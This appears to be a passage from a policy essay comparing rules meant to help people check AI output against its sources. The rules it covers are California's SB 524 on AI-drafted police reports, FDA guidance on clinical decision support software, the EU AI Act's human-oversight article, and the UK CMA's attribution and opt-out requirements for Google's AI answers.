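In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that a leading product, Axon's Draft One, did not save the police report drafts it generated. Once an officer had copied the text into the report and closed the window, the original was gone. Axon had chosen this design partly to spare its customers trouble over disclosing drafts in court. It could fairly point out that nobody keeps the sentences an officer deletes while typing a report by hand, although those sentences, unlike the AI's draft, come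 from a witness.

A saved draft shows where an error came from. Suppose a suspect says "I never hit him" on the recording, but the signed report says he admitted it. If the admission is in the first draft, the AI made the mistake and the officer missed it. If the draft is correct, the officer introduced the mistake. Without the draft, a defence lawyer can still use the recording to show that the report is wrong, but the officer can blame the AI even for their own mistake.

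SB 524, sponsored by the California Public Defenders Association, became law in 2025. Under California Penal Code section 13663, each agency must have a policy requiring any official report written with AI to name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer who prepared the report must also sign it to verify that they have reviewed it and that its facts are correct. According to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail of who used the AI and which recordings the AI worked from.

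The bill's author, Senator Jesse Arreguín, argued that the bill would not stop police from using AI, because products already had most of the necessary features. The California Legislature's analysis gives as examples the notice on the report, the program's name, the audit trail and the saved recordings, but not the first draft, which the complaint about Draft One was about.

Late amendments narrowed the audit trail and established that an AI-written draft is not the officer's official statement, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis. Officers therefore don't have to answer for the draft as if it were their own testimony.

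The law has several gaps. *SB 524*, by the law firm Aleshire & Wynder, says the law covers AI that drafts a report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. An officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot may therefore fall outside it. If the officer has the AI produce several versions, the agency must keep the first but doesn't have to keep the rest. The audit trail identifies the recording, but other rules decide how long the agency keeps that recording. A defendant who wants the draft would have to ask for it under the ordinary rules on sharing evidence.

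The signature requires the officer to look at the report, but not to play the recording. An officer who was at the scene can check much of the draft from memory, which offers some protection, but physicians missed most of the flawed AI-drafted messages despite their expertise.

### Medical software whose advice a clinician can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Since 2016 the law has exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and advise a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Under the statutory wording reproduced by the law firm Hooper Lundy, it must also let that professional "independently review the basis" for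 its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Software that fails this test is still legal, but its maker has to follow the rules for devices, which can mean getting FDA permission before selling it. The law therefore gives companies a commercial reason to show how their software produced its advice.

The FDA's latest guidance, from 29 January 2026, describes what a clinician needs for such a review. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the software or its labelling should identify the intended use, intended patients and required data, and explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds that the clinician should also see the relevant facts about the patient and what information the software lacks.

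Suppose a program recommends halving a patient's dose because of weak kidneys. If it shows only the new dose, the clinician has to trust it or work out the dose independently. If it also shows the kidney test result, the rule it applied and a warning that the patient's weight is missing, the clinician may notice that the test is a year old.

The FDA also considers how much time the clinician has. Its 2022 guidance treated software for urgent decisions as failing a different condition of the exemption. Under the 2026 version, the FDA will consider urgency as part of the test of independent review, along with how automated the software is, according to a second article in the National Law Review. None of the other three laws treats a lack of time as a reason people can't review something. The approach makes sense, because the full text was little help to the evaluators in Wen and colleagues'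 experiment, who had only three minutes.

But the FDA has not defined "time-critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. A decision about a heart attack presumably counts. It is less clear whether a routine prescription does when the doctor has ten minutes for the appointment. The guidance also covers only software for professionals, so it doesn't help a patient who wants to review the basis for a chatbot's advice.

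Covington also notes that the guidance does not address AI. This matters because a language model has no simple rule to display. A clinician can learn how the model performs in general from a description of how the developers trained and tested it, but not why it recommended this drug for this patient. A link to the relevant passage in a treatment guideline would be more useful, provided the passage supports the advice.

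The new guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will not enforce the device rules when that recommendation is the clinically appropriate one. Such software is easier to use, but the clinician no longer sees alternatives that might make them reconsider. The developer also has to judge in advance that only one option is appropriate.

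The law does not require clinicians to read the software's explanation. The test concerns whether the maker intends the software to let them read it, so a program can qualify even if most doctors never do.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act deals more directly with the person who relies on AI. It covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit, exams, public benefits and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

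A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This goes further than the FDA's rule because it requires someone to oversee the system, but that person does not have to compare each output with the original.

Suppose an AI ranks 300 job applications and a recruiter reads the top ten. Even if the recruiter can override the ranking and has taken a course on automation bias, they won't discover that the AI misread the application in 140th place. To find such errors, the employer would have to have someone read a sample of the rejected applications, which Article 14 does not specify.

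The rule in Article 14 that comes closest to requiring people to check the raw evidence covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

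Article 14 also does not require anyone to keep the original documents. Other articles in the same chapter require automatic logs, which organisations must generally keep for at least six months. But a log can record when a system ran without containing the file it summarised.

AI summary tools may be exempt from these rules. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, unless they profile people. The supplier of a tool that condenses a benefits file for a caseworker could argue that the tool only prepares the decision. But if the caseworker reads only the summary, the summary may largely determine the result.

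#### The new dates

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which became part of a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). That is a delay of 16 months for the first group and a year for the second. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14.

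The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to explain in technical detail how companies can comply. A company that follows the published standards will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so much of what "effective" oversight means in practice may depend on those standards. Organisations that supply or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but staff can learn about overreliance without having access to the originals.

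### Google's AI answers in the UK and the EU

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has made the most specific rule about links. It can impose requirements on companies with exceptional power in a digital market, and in October 2025 it decided that Google had such power in search. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets out the decision of 3 June 2026 to regulate how Google uses web content in its AI answers. "Publisher" here means anyone who makes content available on the web.

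Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, and give people a clear way to reach it. The CMA wants readers to be able to check whether the content is true. However, Google may also consider the user's experience, the look of the page and the diversity of sources. The rule doesn't require a link to the exact passage, so a link to a long web page might be enough.

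Google must also let publishers withhold their content from its AI features without ranking them lower in ordinary search results. The opt-out covers training and *grounding* (using web pages to answer a particular question). Google must tell publishers how often people see and click on their content in AI answers, and explain publicly how it attributes sources.

Google objected to many parts of the proposal, and the CMA accepted some of its arguments.

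| Google's objection | The CMA's decision |
|---|---|
| It already has good reasons to attribute content, and a rule could worsen search and reduce clicks | Kept the duty but left the design to Google |
| It is hard to tell which sources contributed significantly to an answer, so it might have to show dozens of irrelevant ones | Dropped the phrase "significant contribution" |
| Figures on factual accuracy would reveal sensitive information to rivals and help people manipulate its systems | Dropped the figures, but Google must explain how it ensures and measures accuracy |
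| Letting publishers withhold single pages would require constant, costly rereading of websites | Found no evidence of this, but allowed nine months instead of six |
| Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode would mislead, because people move between them | Accepted combined figures |

The accuracy figures would have been the most useful to readers. The CMA reasoned that people couldn't compare Google with its rivals if only Google published figures, and said it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services. Both points are reasonable for a competition regulator, but someone deciding whether to open a source needs to know how often Google's answers are wrong, however accurate its rivals are. Without official figures, the public depends on outside audits like the one by Xu and colleagues.

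The CMA also declined to require a special complaints process for publishers whose work Google misattributes, which it thought would be too burdensome because Google's index contains several billion websites. A publisher can use Google's thumbs-down button or withdraw the affected page from AI answers. Withdrawing the page may remove the link in the overview that a reader could have used to discover the mistake.

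The opt-out is therefore a right for publishers and does little to help readers check. If a careful newspaper withdraws, Google may rely on worse sources. The CMA hopes the threat of withdrawal will give Google a stronger reason to treat publishers and their work well.

Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply with most of the requirement. It has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages.

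#### The European Commission's case

The European Commission has not yet imposed a comparable rule. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Google had used publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without properly compensating them or letting them refuse. Such investigations have no legal deadline, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct*.

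In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use Google's opt-out and what would persuade them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Five French publishing organisations added a complaint on 29 October, three months after Google launched its AI answers in France. They argue that publishers depend on Google for readers and have no effective control over how it uses their work. The complaint is not public, and the organisations' statement contains no figures on lost visits (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

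The investigation was still open at that point and could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue. It concerns payment and the right to refuse, so publishers could win without AI answers becoming any easier to check.

### Whether the rules change what people do

The UK's rule has already changed what Google offers. On the day the CMA announced the rule, Google said it would offer an opt-out worldwide, and it did so on 31 August. Google had been developing the opt-out since the CMA's consultation, so regulation probably explains at least the timing.

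Publishers have been slower to respond. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the website Trusted Reviews (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). He said publishers did not want to give up visits from AI answers before they knew from Google's figures how many there were. The Economist Group had not tested Google's AI opt-out either.

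The opt-out also covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a publisher can't leave one and stay in the other. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* calls it a "theoretical right". That may be too pessimistic once publishers have the click data, but the opt-out shows that a legal right can go unused when people can't tell what they would lose by using it.

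Readers may not behave differently even if Google follows the whole rule. The overview stays at the top of the page, where it reduced clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. To judge the attribution rule, the CMA may count the links in AI answers or collect evidence about users' trust. More links don't necessarily lead readers to check more, and Li and Aral found that links raised trust even when they were invalid. The CMA also plans to monitor clicks and visits to publishers' websites, which would at least show whether more people reach the sources.

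A stricter duty to look might not solve this, because people can pass a compulsory stop with a single click, as they could in CoSLR. SB 524 is easier to test than the other laws because agencies must keep both the AI's first draft and the signed report. A researcher with access could count how many reports officers signed without changing a word. Some of those drafts would have needed no changes, so the researcher would also have to compare a random sample with the recordings. The share of the AI's errors that remained in the signed reports would show how well the officers had checked.
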